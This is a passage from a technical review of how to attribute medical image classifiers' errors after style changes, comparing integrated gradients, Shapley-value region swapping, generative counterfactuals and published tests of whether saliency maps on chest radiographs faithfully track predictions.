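Shiiba nevertheless infers from the maps that the networks learned overall contrast rather than signs of disease, because the strongest changes tended to follow the edges of the body, bones and organs. That may be true, but edge filters respond strongly at such edges in any network, including one that identifies the disease correctly.

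### Following the score from one image to the other

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel change is unreliable for large changes, but integrated gradients can handle them. The baseline is the original radiograph, $x$, and the path ends at the restyled one, $\tilde{x}$. By completeness, the attributions add up to the change in the score, $z(\tilde{x}) - z(x)$. A negative value means that restyling the pixel lowered the score. The sum over the lungs estimates how much restyling them contributed to the change.

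The invented classifier from earlier adds the haze in both lungs but cannot score above 4. If restyling lowers the measured haze from 4 to 1 in the left lung and from 2 to 1 in the right, the total falls from 6 to 2 and the score falls from 4 to 2. The gradient at the original image is zero, so the simple product predicts no change. Along the path, the gradient is 0 until the total falls to 4, at the halfway point, and 1 after that, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying each lung's change in haze by this average gives −1.5 for the left lung and −0.5 for the right, which add up to the actual drop of 2.

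Subtracting two ordinary integrated gradients maps, one for each image, also gives a total of −2, but it can assign part of the drop to inputs that didn't change. Suppose a score is the product of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and restyling lowers $b$ from 2 to 1 while $a$ stays at 1. With a baseline of zero, the first map assigns 1 to each input and the second assigns 0.5 to each, so the subtraction shows a loss of 0.5 at both. Integrating gradients along the path from the original input to the restyled one assigns 0 to $a$ and −1 to $b$, the only input that changed.

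Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of map in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*. They used CycleGAN to turn images of one class into images of another and kept the pairs for which the classifier gave the new class a probability of at least 0.8. They copied the highest-ranked pixels of each map from the real image into the generated one. A map's score, which has a maximum of 1, is higher the faster the classifier's output returns to the original class as the copied area grows.

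The hardest dataset consisted of electron microscope images of fly synapses, which the network could classify by neurotransmitter but human experts could not. Integrated gradients scored 0.75 with the paired image as the baseline and 0.56 with an ordinary baseline. A plain difference map scored 0.63 and a random map 0.41. On handwritten digits, the difference map scored 0.84, equal to the best attribution method. A difference map can apparently do well when the generator changes little beyond the features that matter to the classification. However, these pairs differed in content, whereas a style change alters almost every pixel, so a difference map would give much less information about which regions matter.

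### Blending pixels or raising the style

When the path has $m$ equal steps, as in *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024), image $k$ is $x + \frac{k}{m}(\tilde{x}-x)$, a blend of the two radiographs. The ribs line up in the blend, but its texture may match neither radiograph. If the two radiographs have unrelated grain of equal strength, the grain in the halfway blend is 71% as strong. The network may respond to this unusual smoothness, and the attribution would then include that response.

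The alternative is to raise the strength of the style in small steps. In a method such as AdaIN, one can move each channel's mean and standard deviation gradually towards their new values and decode an image at every step. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image at step $k$, pixel $i$ gets

$$A_i \approx \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \left.\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x^{(k)}} \big(x^{(k+1)}_i - x^{(k)}_i\big)$$

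With enough steps, the attributions again add up to the change in score from the first image to the last. The intermediate images should look more like real radiographs if the decoder handles partial styles well, but the first image is now a decoded copy of the radiograph. If the original scores 2.0, its decoded copy 1.7 and the restyled version −1.0, the attributions add up to −2.7. The remaining −0.3 of the full −3.0 change is the effect of reconstruction and should be reported separately.

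For a simple contrast adjustment, blending the two images gives the same result as adjusting the contrast partway, so the two paths are identical. For other styles, the same region can get different values on the two paths, even when both start from the decoded copy and so have the same starting and ending scores. If the regions rank differently on the two paths, we can't tell from either ranking which region was responsible for the error.

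### Swapping regions between the two images

A more direct approach is to run the classifier on images that are only partly restyled. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) describes earlier methods that replace parts of one image with parts of an image from another class until the prediction changes, and adds the requirement that the exchanged parts correspond in meaning. An original radiograph and its restyled version easily meet this requirement, because the same anatomy is at the same place in both.

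Let $m$ be a mask that is 1 in the regions to take from the restyled radiograph and 0 elsewhere. The mixed image is

$$x_m = m\,\tilde{x} + (1-m)\,x$$

The following example uses invented scores. It divides a radiograph into the lungs (L), the heart (H) and everything else, called the border (B). The disease is present, and a positive raw score means that the classifier reports it. Each region's style can be changed or left unchanged, which gives eight possible images.

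| Restyled regions | Raw score | Disease reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Yes |
| L | 1.0 | Yes |
| H | 1.6 | Yes |
| B | 1.2 | Yes |
| L and H | 0.4 | Yes |
| L and B | −0.4 | No |
| H and B | 0.8 | Yes |
| All | −1.0 | No |

Restyling only the lungs of the original radiograph lowers the score by 1.0, only the heart by 0.4, and only the border by 0.8. None of these changes causes the error by itself, but restyling the lungs and border together does. The three separate drops add up to only 2.2 of the 3.0 points.

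One can also start from the fully restyled image and restore one region at a time. Restoring the lungs leaves only H and B restyled, so the score rises from −1.0 to 0.8 and the classifier reports the disease again. Restoring only the border raises the score to 0.4, which also corrects the error. Restoring only the heart raises it to −0.4, which is too low to correct the error.

The CNN makes the error only when the lungs and the border are restyled together. Restyling only one region of the original radiograph does not cause the error, and restoring either the lungs or the border in the restyled image prevents it. Neither test alone would have shown that the error needs both changes.

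The lungs and border also reinforce each other. Restyling the lungs alone lowers the score by 1.0 and restyling the border alone lowers it by 0.8, but restyling both lowers it by 2.4, which is 0.6 more than the sum. This extra 0.6 is an interaction that can't be attributed to either region alone. That is why the influence of the lungs is 1.0 when nothing else is restyled and 1.8 when everything else is.

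### Sharing out the drop

Shapley values turn these different effects into one number per region. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine restyling the regions one after another and recording how much the score falls when it is the turn of the lungs. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

| Order | Drop when the lungs are restyled |
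|---|---|
| L, H, B | 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 |
| L, B, H | 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 |
| H, L, B | 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 |
| B, L, H | 1.2 − (−0.4) = 1.6 |
| H, B, L | 0.8 − (−1.0) = 1.8 |
| B, H, L | 0.8 − (−1.0) = 1.8 |

$$\phi_L = \frac{1.0+1.0+1.2+1.6+1.8+1.8}{6} = 1.4$$

The same calculation gives 0.5 for the heart and 1.1 for the border, and the three shares add up to the drop of 3.0. In general, for a set $N$ of $n$ regions, the share of region $r$ is

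$$\phi_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{r\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[z(x_S) - z(x_{S\cup\{r\}})\big]$$

where $x_S$ is the image with only the regions in $S$ restyled. Wang, Lin and colleagues favour Shapley values because no other rule has all of four properties. The shares add up to the total, regions with interchangeable effects get equal shares, a region whose effect never depends on the others gets exactly that effect, and the shares for a sum of two scores are the sums of the separate shares.

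These properties make the division consistent, but it isn't the only reasonable description of the cause. The heart's share of the fall in the score is 0.5, yet changing the heart makes no difference to the answer in any row of the first table. Applying the same calculation to the answer (1 if the classifier misses the disease, 0 if not) gives the lungs and border 0.5 each and the heart 0. These shares explain the error rather than the fall in the score.

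The number of images also grows quickly with the number of regions. Ten regions need 1,024 images, and an 8 × 8 grid would need about 18 quintillion. Researchers therefore average over a random sample of orders. With 20 regions and 200 random orders, this takes roughly 4,000 runs of the classifier. It takes less computation to pick out a few candidate regions with integrated gradients and then test those by swapping them, much as Eckstein and colleagues did.

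### Objections to swapping regions

The mixed images contain seams. If restyling darkens the lungs by 20 grey levels, pasting them into the original creates a step of about 20 levels around their border. That step could change the score by itself, as could the edge of a grey occlusion square. Eckstein and colleagues softened the edges of their masks with a Gaussian blur of 11 pixels on images 128 pixels wide. On a radiograph 35 cm across, the same proportion would be 3 cm, so the soft edge could cover a whole nodule. The blur weakens the seam but also makes it less clear which region is being tested.

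Swapping in both directions helps correct for the seam, which is in the same place whether only the lungs are restyled or only the lungs are restored. Suppose the seam lowers the raw score by 0.4 in both images. The measured influence of the lungs is then 1.0 instead of 0.6 in the first image, and 1.8 instead of 2.2 in the second, but the average is 1.4 with or without the seam. A real seam may not affect both images equally, so a control is still worthwhile. One control is to paste in lungs with a different style of similar strength that leaves the classifier's answer correct when applied to the whole image. If the score falls just as far, the seam or the mixture of styles is a likely cause.

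The results also depend on how one draws the regions. Treating both lungs as one region can hide that only one matters, while treating them separately can hide an effect that occurs only when both change. Anatomical regions are easy for a doctor to interpret, but a network may not use the same divisions. When Wang, Lin and colleagues grouped altered pixels by how strongly they interacted, the groups did not match recognisable parts of the picture. In a portrait, for example, one group covered the neck, the hair and other areas.

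Regional analysis is still useful if it is repeated with more than one division. One can fix the anatomical outlines before seeing any scores, then repeat the test with a grid of equal squares, and again after shifting the grid. A conclusion about the lungs deserves little confidence if it disappears when the grid moves by half a square. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that their regional results changed little with grid size, although they studied pixel attacks on photographs.

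The most serious difficulty is that style is usually a property of the whole image. If a CNN computes its score from channel averages and a style change shifts a channel by the same amount everywhere, each region contributes to the drop in score only in proportion to its area.

The worked example could be close to such a case. Suppose the lungs cover 40% of the image, the heart 15% and the border 45%. If only area mattered, their shares of the 3.0 points would be 1.2, 0.45 and 1.35. The actual shares of 1.4, 0.5 and 1.1 are not very different. The lungs and border, which cause the error together, also make up 85% of the image. The classifier may therefore fail because most of the image is restyled, rather than because of those two regions in particular.

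To check this, one could divide the image into 49 squares, restyle a random half of them, and repeat this 100 times with different squares. If the score falls by about the same amount each time, location hardly matters, and no particular region caused the error. If it falls sharply only when certain squares are restyled, the effect is regional. Restyling so many squares creates many seams, which makes the control with a harmless style even more important.

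A classifier may also respond to the contrast between regions. If its output depends on how dark the lungs are relative to the surrounding tissue, darkening the whole image equally may have no effect, while darkening only the lungs causes an error. Swapping regions would then reveal a real sensitivity that did not cause the original error, because a fully restyled radiograph has no mismatch in style between regions. This may be happening if a partly restyled image scores lower than the fully restyled one.

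### Generating a different image instead

Swapping regions shows where a change matters, but not what the classifier saw there. Generative counterfactuals try to show this by producing a version of the radiograph that would get a different score. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, do so with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it. If $u$ is the compressed version, $D$ the decoder and $f$ the classifier's output, they compute

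$$u_\lambda = u + \lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(u))}{\partial u}$$

and decode $u_\lambda$ for a range of values of $\lambda$. Positive values raise the classifier's prediction and negative ones lower it. Played in sequence, the images form a short video in which, for example, the heart shrinks as the prediction of an enlarged heart falls.

This resembles a gradient attack, but the result is limited to images the decoder can produce, which in principle rules out the faint, scattered pixel changes of an ordinary attack. The explanation therefore also depends on the autoencoder. When Cohen and colleagues used more numbers to encode each image, the changes became spotty and did not clearly alter how the disease looked. When they used too few, the autoencoder lost small structures such as ribs.

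Two radiologists tested the videos by each reviewing 240 predictions from one classifier, half of them false positives. They saw each case twice, once with three ordinary attribution maps and once with the video and a map made from it, and rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. With the video, their confidence rose by 0.15 points for correct predictions (p = 0.01) and by 0.04 for false positives, though the second increase could easily be chance (p = 0.57).

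A good explanation should lower confidence in a false positive, but the videos did not. The gain for correct predictions was also small. The videos may still reveal what a classifier relies on. One radiologist thought the classifier was using chest tubes to predict a collapsed lung. Chest tubes are a treatment for that condition, so they would be an effective shortcut.

*CheXplaining in Style* (Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues, 2022) adapted another method, StyleEx, to radiographs from CheXpert. StyleEx trains an image generator alongside a fixed classifier, then searches the generator's internal controls for those that most affect the classifier's score. For images 256 pixels wide, the original search tries 3,040 controls one at a time. Atad and colleagues combined the controls into a few main directions and tried only eight, which cut the search from 12 hours to 5 minutes. The faster search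 could still reverse the classifier's answer for 91 to 95% of the images, depending on the disease, compared with 94 to 96% for the original search.

The term "style" can be confusing because the generator's style controls also change content. In one example the heart became wider, and in another a pacemaker appeared. Radiologists examined changed versions of 10 images that the classifier had labelled healthy and found most of the main signs of the relevant diseases. This suggests the generator can depict these diseases, but the test was small and provides weaker evidence about what the classifier uses.

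Both methods search for a change that would alter the classifier's prediction, but for a restyled radiograph, this may not be the change that caused the error. If the generator was trained only on ordinary radiographs, its reconstruction may also remove the style, and perhaps the error with it, before the search begins. Comparing the classifier's scores on the restyled radiograph and its reconstruction would reveal this.

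A generated image needs a regional test as well, because the generator may add features that have little effect on the classifier's score. Atad and colleagues take the pacemaker in their generated image as a sign that the classifier associates pacemakers with an enlarged heart. But patients with heart disease often have pacemakers, so the generator may have added one simply because the two occur together in its training images. Copying only the pacemaker into the original radiograph, and then removing only the pacemaker from the generated one, would show how much it affects the score.

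## Whether attribution maps track the model's prediction

Swapping regions measures their influence directly, but it takes many runs of the classifier. An attribution map needs much less computation and can suggest which regions to test, as long as it changes when the classifier's use of the image changes. In experiments on chest radiographs, however, researchers reversed a classifier's answers with little change to its maps. They also shifted the maps' highlights to a corner of the image without changing the answers.

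### When the map misses the lesion

Suppose a classifier correctly reports a pneumothorax, but its attribution map highlights a chest tube instead of the dark rim of leaked air. The classifier may have used the air and the attribution method failed to show it, or the classifier may have learned to use the tube as a shortcut. A map is faithful if it reflects what the model uses, and plausible if it agrees with what a radiologist would point to. If the classifier relies on the tube, this map is faithful but implausible, and a map that highlighted the air would be plausible but unfaithful.

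Researchers often fail to distinguish whether an attribution map tracks the model's prediction from whether it matches human reasoning. *Saliency-Bench*, a collection of tests for attribution methods, judges them by whether they highlight regions that influence the prediction, "aligning the model's rationale with human reasoning". These aims conflict whenever the model relies on something a human would ignore.

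Plausibility is easier to measure because it only requires an outline of the disease. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) compared maps from eight attribution methods with outlines of pneumothorax and boxes around pneumonia, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). At a given cutoff, precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of outlined pixels that are highlighted. The AUPRC summarises both over all cutoffs. A perfect map scores 1, and a random map scores about the fraction of the image that the disease covers, or 0.02 if it covers 2%.

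For comparison, the team trained two networks on the outlines, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia. Their earlier manuscript, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), also gives the score of a crude guess, the average of all the outlines in the training and validation images.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
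| Worst attribution method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best attribution method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on outlines | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which groups pixels into regions and ranks the regions by their integrated gradients, was the best method on both datasets. It was the only one that beat the average outline by a statistically significant margin. The average outline is the same for every patient and uses nothing from the classifier, so it cannot be faithful to the classifier. Yet it located pneumonia better than seven of the eight methods, so a good localisation score is poor evidence of faithfulness.

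A bad score is hard to interpret too. Arun and colleagues point out that a classifier could detect a pneumothorax from a chest tube, which may lie mostly outside the pneumothorax's outline. It could also use low lung volume or the look of an image from a portable X-ray machine, both of which suggest that the patient is already in hospital. A faithful map of such a classifier would score badly. For locating disease, they recommend a network trained on outlines. Such a network is only indirectly useful for studying a style error. It may outline the pneumothorax that the classifier missed, which would provide a region to swap, but it can't show why the classifier missed it.

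Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven methods on ten findings against radiologists' outlines. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on findings that were small or had complex shapes. Part of this gap may have nothing to do with the classifier's reasoning, because a grid of 7 × 7 cells cannot trace a small or intricate outline.

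They also found that Grad-CAM located disease better when the model was more confident. This complicates comparisons before and after a style change. If restyling lowers the score for pneumonia from 3 to −1, the map may become less plausible simply because low-scoring images tend to have worse maps. Maps of unaltered radiographs that score near −1 would show how much worse to expect. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* reports a similar pattern across 47 patients with brain tumours. When the network outlined a tumour less accurately, less of the attribution tended to fall inside it, with a rank correlation of 0.41.

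Measuring a map's faithfulness requires changing the image and recording how the prediction changes. A common test starts from a blurred copy, restores the pixels in order of their rank in the map, and records how quickly the correct prediction returns. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, some of the better-looking maps of chest radiographs scored below a random mask on a test of this kind. On brain scans, the best method scored only 0.084, and Grad-CAM and several versions of integrated gradients scored close to zero. These scores may partly reflect the test, because a half-restored image is as unlike a classifier's training images as one with a grey square over the lung. Still, they are a reason not to choose a method by how sensible its maps look.

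### Scrambling the weights

The weight-randomisation test checks a more basic requirement, which is that a classifier's maps should change when its weights are replaced with random numbers. The weights store what the classifier has learned about disease, so maps that stay the same cannot reflect that learning.

Arun and colleagues applied the test to InceptionV3, a CNN they had trained on both datasets. They randomised its last layer, then the layers before it one group at a time, until no trained weights were left. They measured the SSIM between the original map and the map from the fully randomised network. An attribution method passed if this SSIM was lower than the average SSIM between maps of two different patients, calculated over 50 random pairs.

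On pneumothorax, five of the eight methods failed: the input gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, a smoothed version of integrated gradients, and XRAI. On pneumonia, only integrated gradients and XRAI failed, even though XRAI located disease best. Grad-CAM passed on both datasets. A method can apparently produce plausible maps from the structure of the image while depending little on the classifier.

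The team's measurements of how well maps from the randomised network located disease also support this reading. SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients located pneumonia better with random weights than with trained ones. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network) showed no significant difference.

A map can fail the test even if it depends on the weights. In integrated gradients, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ depends on the radiograph and the baseline but not on the network. Even with random weights, the map therefore retains a faint picture of the patient's ribs and heart, which alone could keep it more similar to the original map than to another patient's. The input gradient must depend on the weights because it is a derivative of the network's output, yet it failed on one dataset and passed on the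 other. The result evidently depends on the data and the similarity measure as well as on the method.

Passing the test proves even less, because a method can pass while ignoring the radiograph. A method that simply printed the network's weights as a grid of grey squares would pass, since its maps would change completely when the weights did. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* therefore treats the test as a minimum requirement. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, found that five of six methods passed it on X-rays of the arm and shoulder. But all six located abnormalities less well than radiologists did, with AUPRCs of 0.44 to 0.59 compared with the radiologists' average of 0.82.

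The randomisation test also does not measure how maps respond to a style attack, because it changes the model's weights rather than the image. A method could pass the test and still produce maps that move at random, or hardly at all, when someone restyles the radiograph and leaves the weights unchanged.

### Maps from retrained networks

Arun and colleagues' other two criteria compare maps across networks. Repeatability is the similarity between maps from two networks of the same design, trained from different starting weights. Reproducibility is the similarity between maps from two different designs, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121. On pneumothorax, two separately trained U-Nets produced almost the same outlines, with an SSIM of 0.98. XRAI, the most repeatable attribution method, reached 0.64. On pneumonia, XRAI reached 0.84, slightly above the RetinaNet's 0.80. SmoothGrad was the least repeatable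 method on both tasks, with 0.18 on pneumothorax and 0.27 on pneumonia.

Agreement between maps of different models is the weakest of the criteria as a test of faithfulness. If one copy of the classifier relies on the chest tube and another on the air, faithful maps should differ, and Arun and colleagues concede that maps of different models need not agree. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* trained classifiers on CheXpert five times, changing only the random starting weights. The overlap between maps and expert annotations varied substantially from run to run, but so did accuracy, which suggests that the networks differed.

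### Prediction-saliency correlation

None of these criteria tests whether the map and the prediction change together. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) proposed prediction-saliency correlation (PSC) to measure this in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*. They require a map to be sensitive, meaning that it changes when altering the image substantially changes the prediction, and robust, meaning that it stays the same when the prediction is unchanged and the content of the image is intact.

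To compute the PSC, one alters each image $i$ in a test set and measures how far its prediction moved, $d_i$, and how far its map moved, $s_i$. Both are Jensen–Shannon divergences, the measure behind Repetto and colleagues' agreement score. On a scale from 0 to 1, a fall in the probability of atelectasis from 67% to 2% counts as about 0.40. The PSC is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists:

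$$\mathrm{PSC} = \frac{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

A value of 1 means that larger changes in the prediction go with proportionally larger changes in the map, and 0 means that the two have no linear relation. Zhang and colleagues consider a value above 0.5 high.

The PSC can mislead because a correlation ignores the overall size of the changes. Suppose the predictions for three images move by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If the maps move by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the PSC is a perfect 1, although the changes in the maps are too small to see. If the maps move by 0.61, 0.60 and 0.62, the PSC is only 0.5, although every map has changed drastically. The PSC therefore needs to be reported alongside a measure of how much the maps changed, for which Zhang and colleagues use SSIM.

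The study used a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-121, both trained on CheXpert to detect five findings: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. It used 191,027 frontal radiographs to train and tune the networks, but only 202 to test them. Both networks reached an average AUROC of 0.88 on the unaltered images.

In the sensitivity experiment, the team altered the pixels of each radiograph to reverse the classifier's prediction while keeping the map as close as possible to the original. In the robustness experiment, they kept the prediction steady while shifting the map towards a square in the top right corner. The table shows the results for the DenseNet-121, averaged over the five findings.

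| | Answer reversed: SSIM with original map | Answer reversed: PSC | Answer kept: SSIM with original map | Answer kept: SSIM with corner square | Answer kept: PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
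| XRAI | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

Reversing the answers lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.04, so the network ranked almost every diseased image below the healthy ones, but the maps stayed fairly similar. In the robustness experiment, the AUROC remained at 0.88, but the maps came to look more like the corner square than like the original maps. The abstract gives the highest PSC as 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38) for sensitivity and 0.12 (0.0 to 0.25) for robustness. The tables give values 0.01 higher, a difference too small to matter.

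The low PSC in the robustness experiment is not very informative. The attack keeps every prediction nearly unchanged, so all the $d_i$ are close to zero and their remaining variation is mostly noise. The correlation would therefore be near zero however much the maps changed. The SSIM figures are better evidence, because they show that the maps changed substantially.

The sensitivity experiment has a similar complication, because the attack could choose any alteration that left the map nearly unchanged. The images are therefore the worst cases it could find, not a sample of how classifiers usually fail. The SSIM values of 0.76 and above also lack a reference point, such as Arun and colleagues' similarity between the maps of different patients. If unrelated maps scored 0.6 because both are largely blank, a score of 0.76 would not show that the map had barely changed.

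### Could a radiologist see the alterations?

Zhang and colleagues showed two radiologists 270 pairs of radiographs, each with an original and an altered image, and asked which one was altered. The sensitivity experiment supplied 120 pairs and the robustness experiment 150. Both readers had first practised on a separate set of 150 labelled pairs. The reader with 15 years of experience in chest imaging picked the altered image in 121 pairs (44.8%), and the reader with two years picked it in 63 (23.3%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the alterations are hard to spot and suggest that experience helps.

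Someone guessing would get about 135 right. The experienced reader's 121 is compatible with guessing, but the less experienced reader's 63 is almost nine standard deviations below 135. Unless readers could answer "not sure" and the study counted this as wrong, the less experienced reader must have seen a difference and mistaken the altered image for the original. So at least some of the alterations may have been visible. The study also did not check whether the diagnosis stayed the same, which the clinical test for a style change requires. The diagnosis very probably did stay the same, because the pixel changes were so small.

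### A commercial classifier

The attacks on the ResNet and DenseNet used the networks' weights. Zhang and colleagues tested a classifier whose weights they did not have, a research prototype from a commercial vendor, by feeding it images they had altered using three networks of their own. The prototype's AUROC fell by 8.6% on average over four findings, while the SSIM between its maps before and after the alterations exceeded 0.88 for each finding. Zhang and colleagues infer that the maps may be irrelevant to the prototype's output.

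That claim is too strong. A fall of 8.6% in AUROC means that the prototype still ranked most image pairs the same way, so one would expect most of the maps to change little as well. The average SSIM combines images whose scores fell sharply with others whose scores barely changed. A fairer test would have reported SSIM separately for the radiographs whose classification changed. The experiment does show that someone without access to a commercial classifier's weights can alter its predictions without visibly altering its average map.

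### Why a prediction can move without its map

In the invented linear model used earlier to explain FGSM, shifting every pixel by one grey level lowered the score by about 4. A linear model's gradient map is its weights, so the map is identical before and after the shift, with an SSIM of 1, and still correctly describes what the model uses. A map that stays the same when the prediction changes is therefore not necessarily unfaithful.

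Integrated gradients with a black baseline would register the change, but too faintly to see on the map. A mid-grey pixel with the average weight of 0.01 has an attribution of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and the attack changes it by 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, which is less than 1% of its value. Over 102,400 pixels, these changes add up to the full 4-point drop, so comparing the maps' totals would reveal it. Dividing each map by its total, as the Jensen–Shannon divergence normally requires, would remove this difference.

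For a real CNN, a small alteration $\delta$ has two separate effects:

$$z(x+\delta)-z(x) \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i, \qquad g_i(x+\delta)-g_i(x) \approx \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$, and $H_{ij}$ is how much that gradient changes when pixel $j$ gets brighter. The change in the score depends on the gradient, and the change in the gradient map depends on $H$. With about 100,000 pixels to adjust, an attacker has many ways to make one sum large while keeping the other small.

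The same equations explain the maps that moved to the corner. For the input gradient, such a map correctly shows that the score is more sensitive to small changes in the corner once the image is altered. But it would be wrong to conclude that the classifier's evidence for atelectasis now comes from the corner.

### Consequences for a measured shift

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the attribution maps changed less for images where the model's answer reversed (average SSIMs of 0.76 to 0.88) than for images where it stayed the same (0.32 to 0.54). A rule that treated an SSIM below 0.65 as a sign of error would therefore pass the reversed answers as normal and flag the unchanged ones. Any other cutoff between 0.54 and 0.76 would do the same.

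In practice, one usually knows whether the prediction has changed and uses the map to find which region was responsible. If the map stays over the left lung while the prediction reverses, this does not establish that the error comes from the left lung, or that no regional change occurred, because the sensitivity experiment shows that the score can fall through tiny contributions from across the image. Nor does a jump from the left lung to a corner establish that the classifier has begun to rely on the corner, since the robustness experiment shows that the map can jump this way without any change in the prediction.

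Zhang and colleagues warn that several methods can give consistent maps that are all unfaithful, so agreement between methods is only a partial safeguard. Most of the methods in the table use the same gradients, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Swapping the corner between the two images does not involve the gradients. If restoring the original corner does not change the score, the corner did not cause the error, even if the maps highlight it.

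### Do ordinary style changes have the same effect?

Zhang and colleagues' images show that a prediction can change while the map stays the same, but not how often this happens. Xu and colleagues' style attack searches for a wrong answer without taking the map into account, so it would find the rare alterations that leave the map unchanged only by coincidence. Style changes are also large, and the approximations above hold only for small changes. Changing the texture of a whole radiograph switches many of the network's internal units on or off, which changes its gradients as well as its score.

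Attribution maps therefore probably stay unchanged through an error less often after a style change than in the sensitivity experiment, though this may still occur. In Rodriguez and colleagues' study, some maps barely changed when an ordinary PGD attack caused errors in their ResNet-50, and that attack, like a style change, did not target the maps.

The opposite problem, a map that changes while the prediction stays the same, can occur without an attack. Repetto and colleagues reduced image contrast without lowering a DenseNet-121's accuracy, but the SSIM between its integrated gradients maps was only 0.58. In Zhang and colleagues' sensitivity experiment, the same method and network design gave an SSIM of 0.88 after an attack had reversed the predictions. The two numbers are only roughly comparable because the data and map preparation differ. But a harmless contrast change can evidently alter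 a map more than a damaging attack does, and this problem is the greater danger for anyone studying style changes.

To measure a PSC for style changes, one could restyle a set of radiographs at random, without optimising for the map or the prediction, and correlate the changes in the maps with the changes in the predictions. The restyling would have to be equally strong throughout. Otherwise, stronger restyling would change both the predictions and the maps more, and even a drawing of the radiograph's edges, which doesn't depend on the classifier, would have a high PSC. Zhang and colleagues plan to adapt their alterations to simulate differences between patients, diseases and imaging settings, which would be closer to such a test.

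### Later attacks on maps

The networks in these studies are old designs, and Arun and colleagues' results date from 2020, but newer evidence gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. Repetto and colleagues' 2026 attack on a DenseNet-121's maps gave Grad-CAM an SSIM of 0.33, almost the same as Zhang and colleagues' 0.32. SmoothGrad held up better under Repetto and colleagues' attack, at 0.74 against 0.51. This may be because Repetto and colleagues only pushed down the highest-ranked pixels, while Zhang and colleagues also pulled the map towards a chosen place.

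These attacks require the network's weights. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, describe one that needs only the classifier's predictions and maps. It works on photographs, and it has a single step. If the classifier labels a picture "dog" and ranks "cat" second, the attack takes the cat picture that the classifier is most sure of and computes its map. It selects the cat picture's highest-ranked pixels and blends them faintly into the dog picture at the same positions:

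$$\hat{x}_i = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,\bar{x}_i$$

where $x$ is the dog picture and $\bar{x}$ the cat picture. With $\alpha$ at 0.06, a pixel with a grey level of 100 moves to 106 if the cat picture has 200 there. All other pixels stay as they were.

Pesce and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.03 to 0.15 on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using the input gradient, integrated gradients and a method based on Shapley values. The maps changed much more than under random noise with the same $\alpha$. The classifier's confidence usually changed by less than 5 percentage points on average, and by more than 10 only at high values of $\alpha$. The transformer's predictions were steadier than the ResNet's, but its maps were easier to change, so a model whose predictions resist attack doesn't necessarily have reliable maps.

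The comparison with noise makes the attack look somewhat more effective than it is, because the blended images differ more from the originals than the noisy ones do. Pesce and colleagues also did not test radiographs. Faintly blending in parts of a diseased chest might add signs of disease, in which case the map should shift. Even so, the attack is closer to an ordinary alteration than earlier attacks were, since it involves no search over pixels. It suggests that a map can shift substantially after a simple blend not tuned to the network's weights.

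### Classifiers with built-in maps

Another approach is to design the classifier so that its map always matches its prediction. *MedicalPatchNet* divides a chest radiograph into patches, scores each one independently and averages the scores. The patch scores are the map. If restyling the image lowers the average by 1 point, the changes in the patch scores must average −1, so the difference between the maps before and after restyling shows exactly how much each patch contributed to the drop. Measuring this regional influence would otherwise take many swaps. Because no patch affects another's score, there are also no interactions to divide among the patches.

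The drawback is that the classifier scores each patch without using its surroundings. Judging whether a heart is enlarged means comparing its width with that of the chest, and no small patch spans the chest. The classifier would have to rely on local clues, perhaps including a pacemaker. Its map would then be faithful but implausible, and a radiologist would have reason to distrust the classifier rather than the map. The map also explains only this classifier. If a hospital uses an ordinary DenseNet, running *MedicalPatchNet* on a restyled version of the same radiograph does not measure what happened inside the DenseNet.

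## When a highlighted region is evidence of a vulnerability

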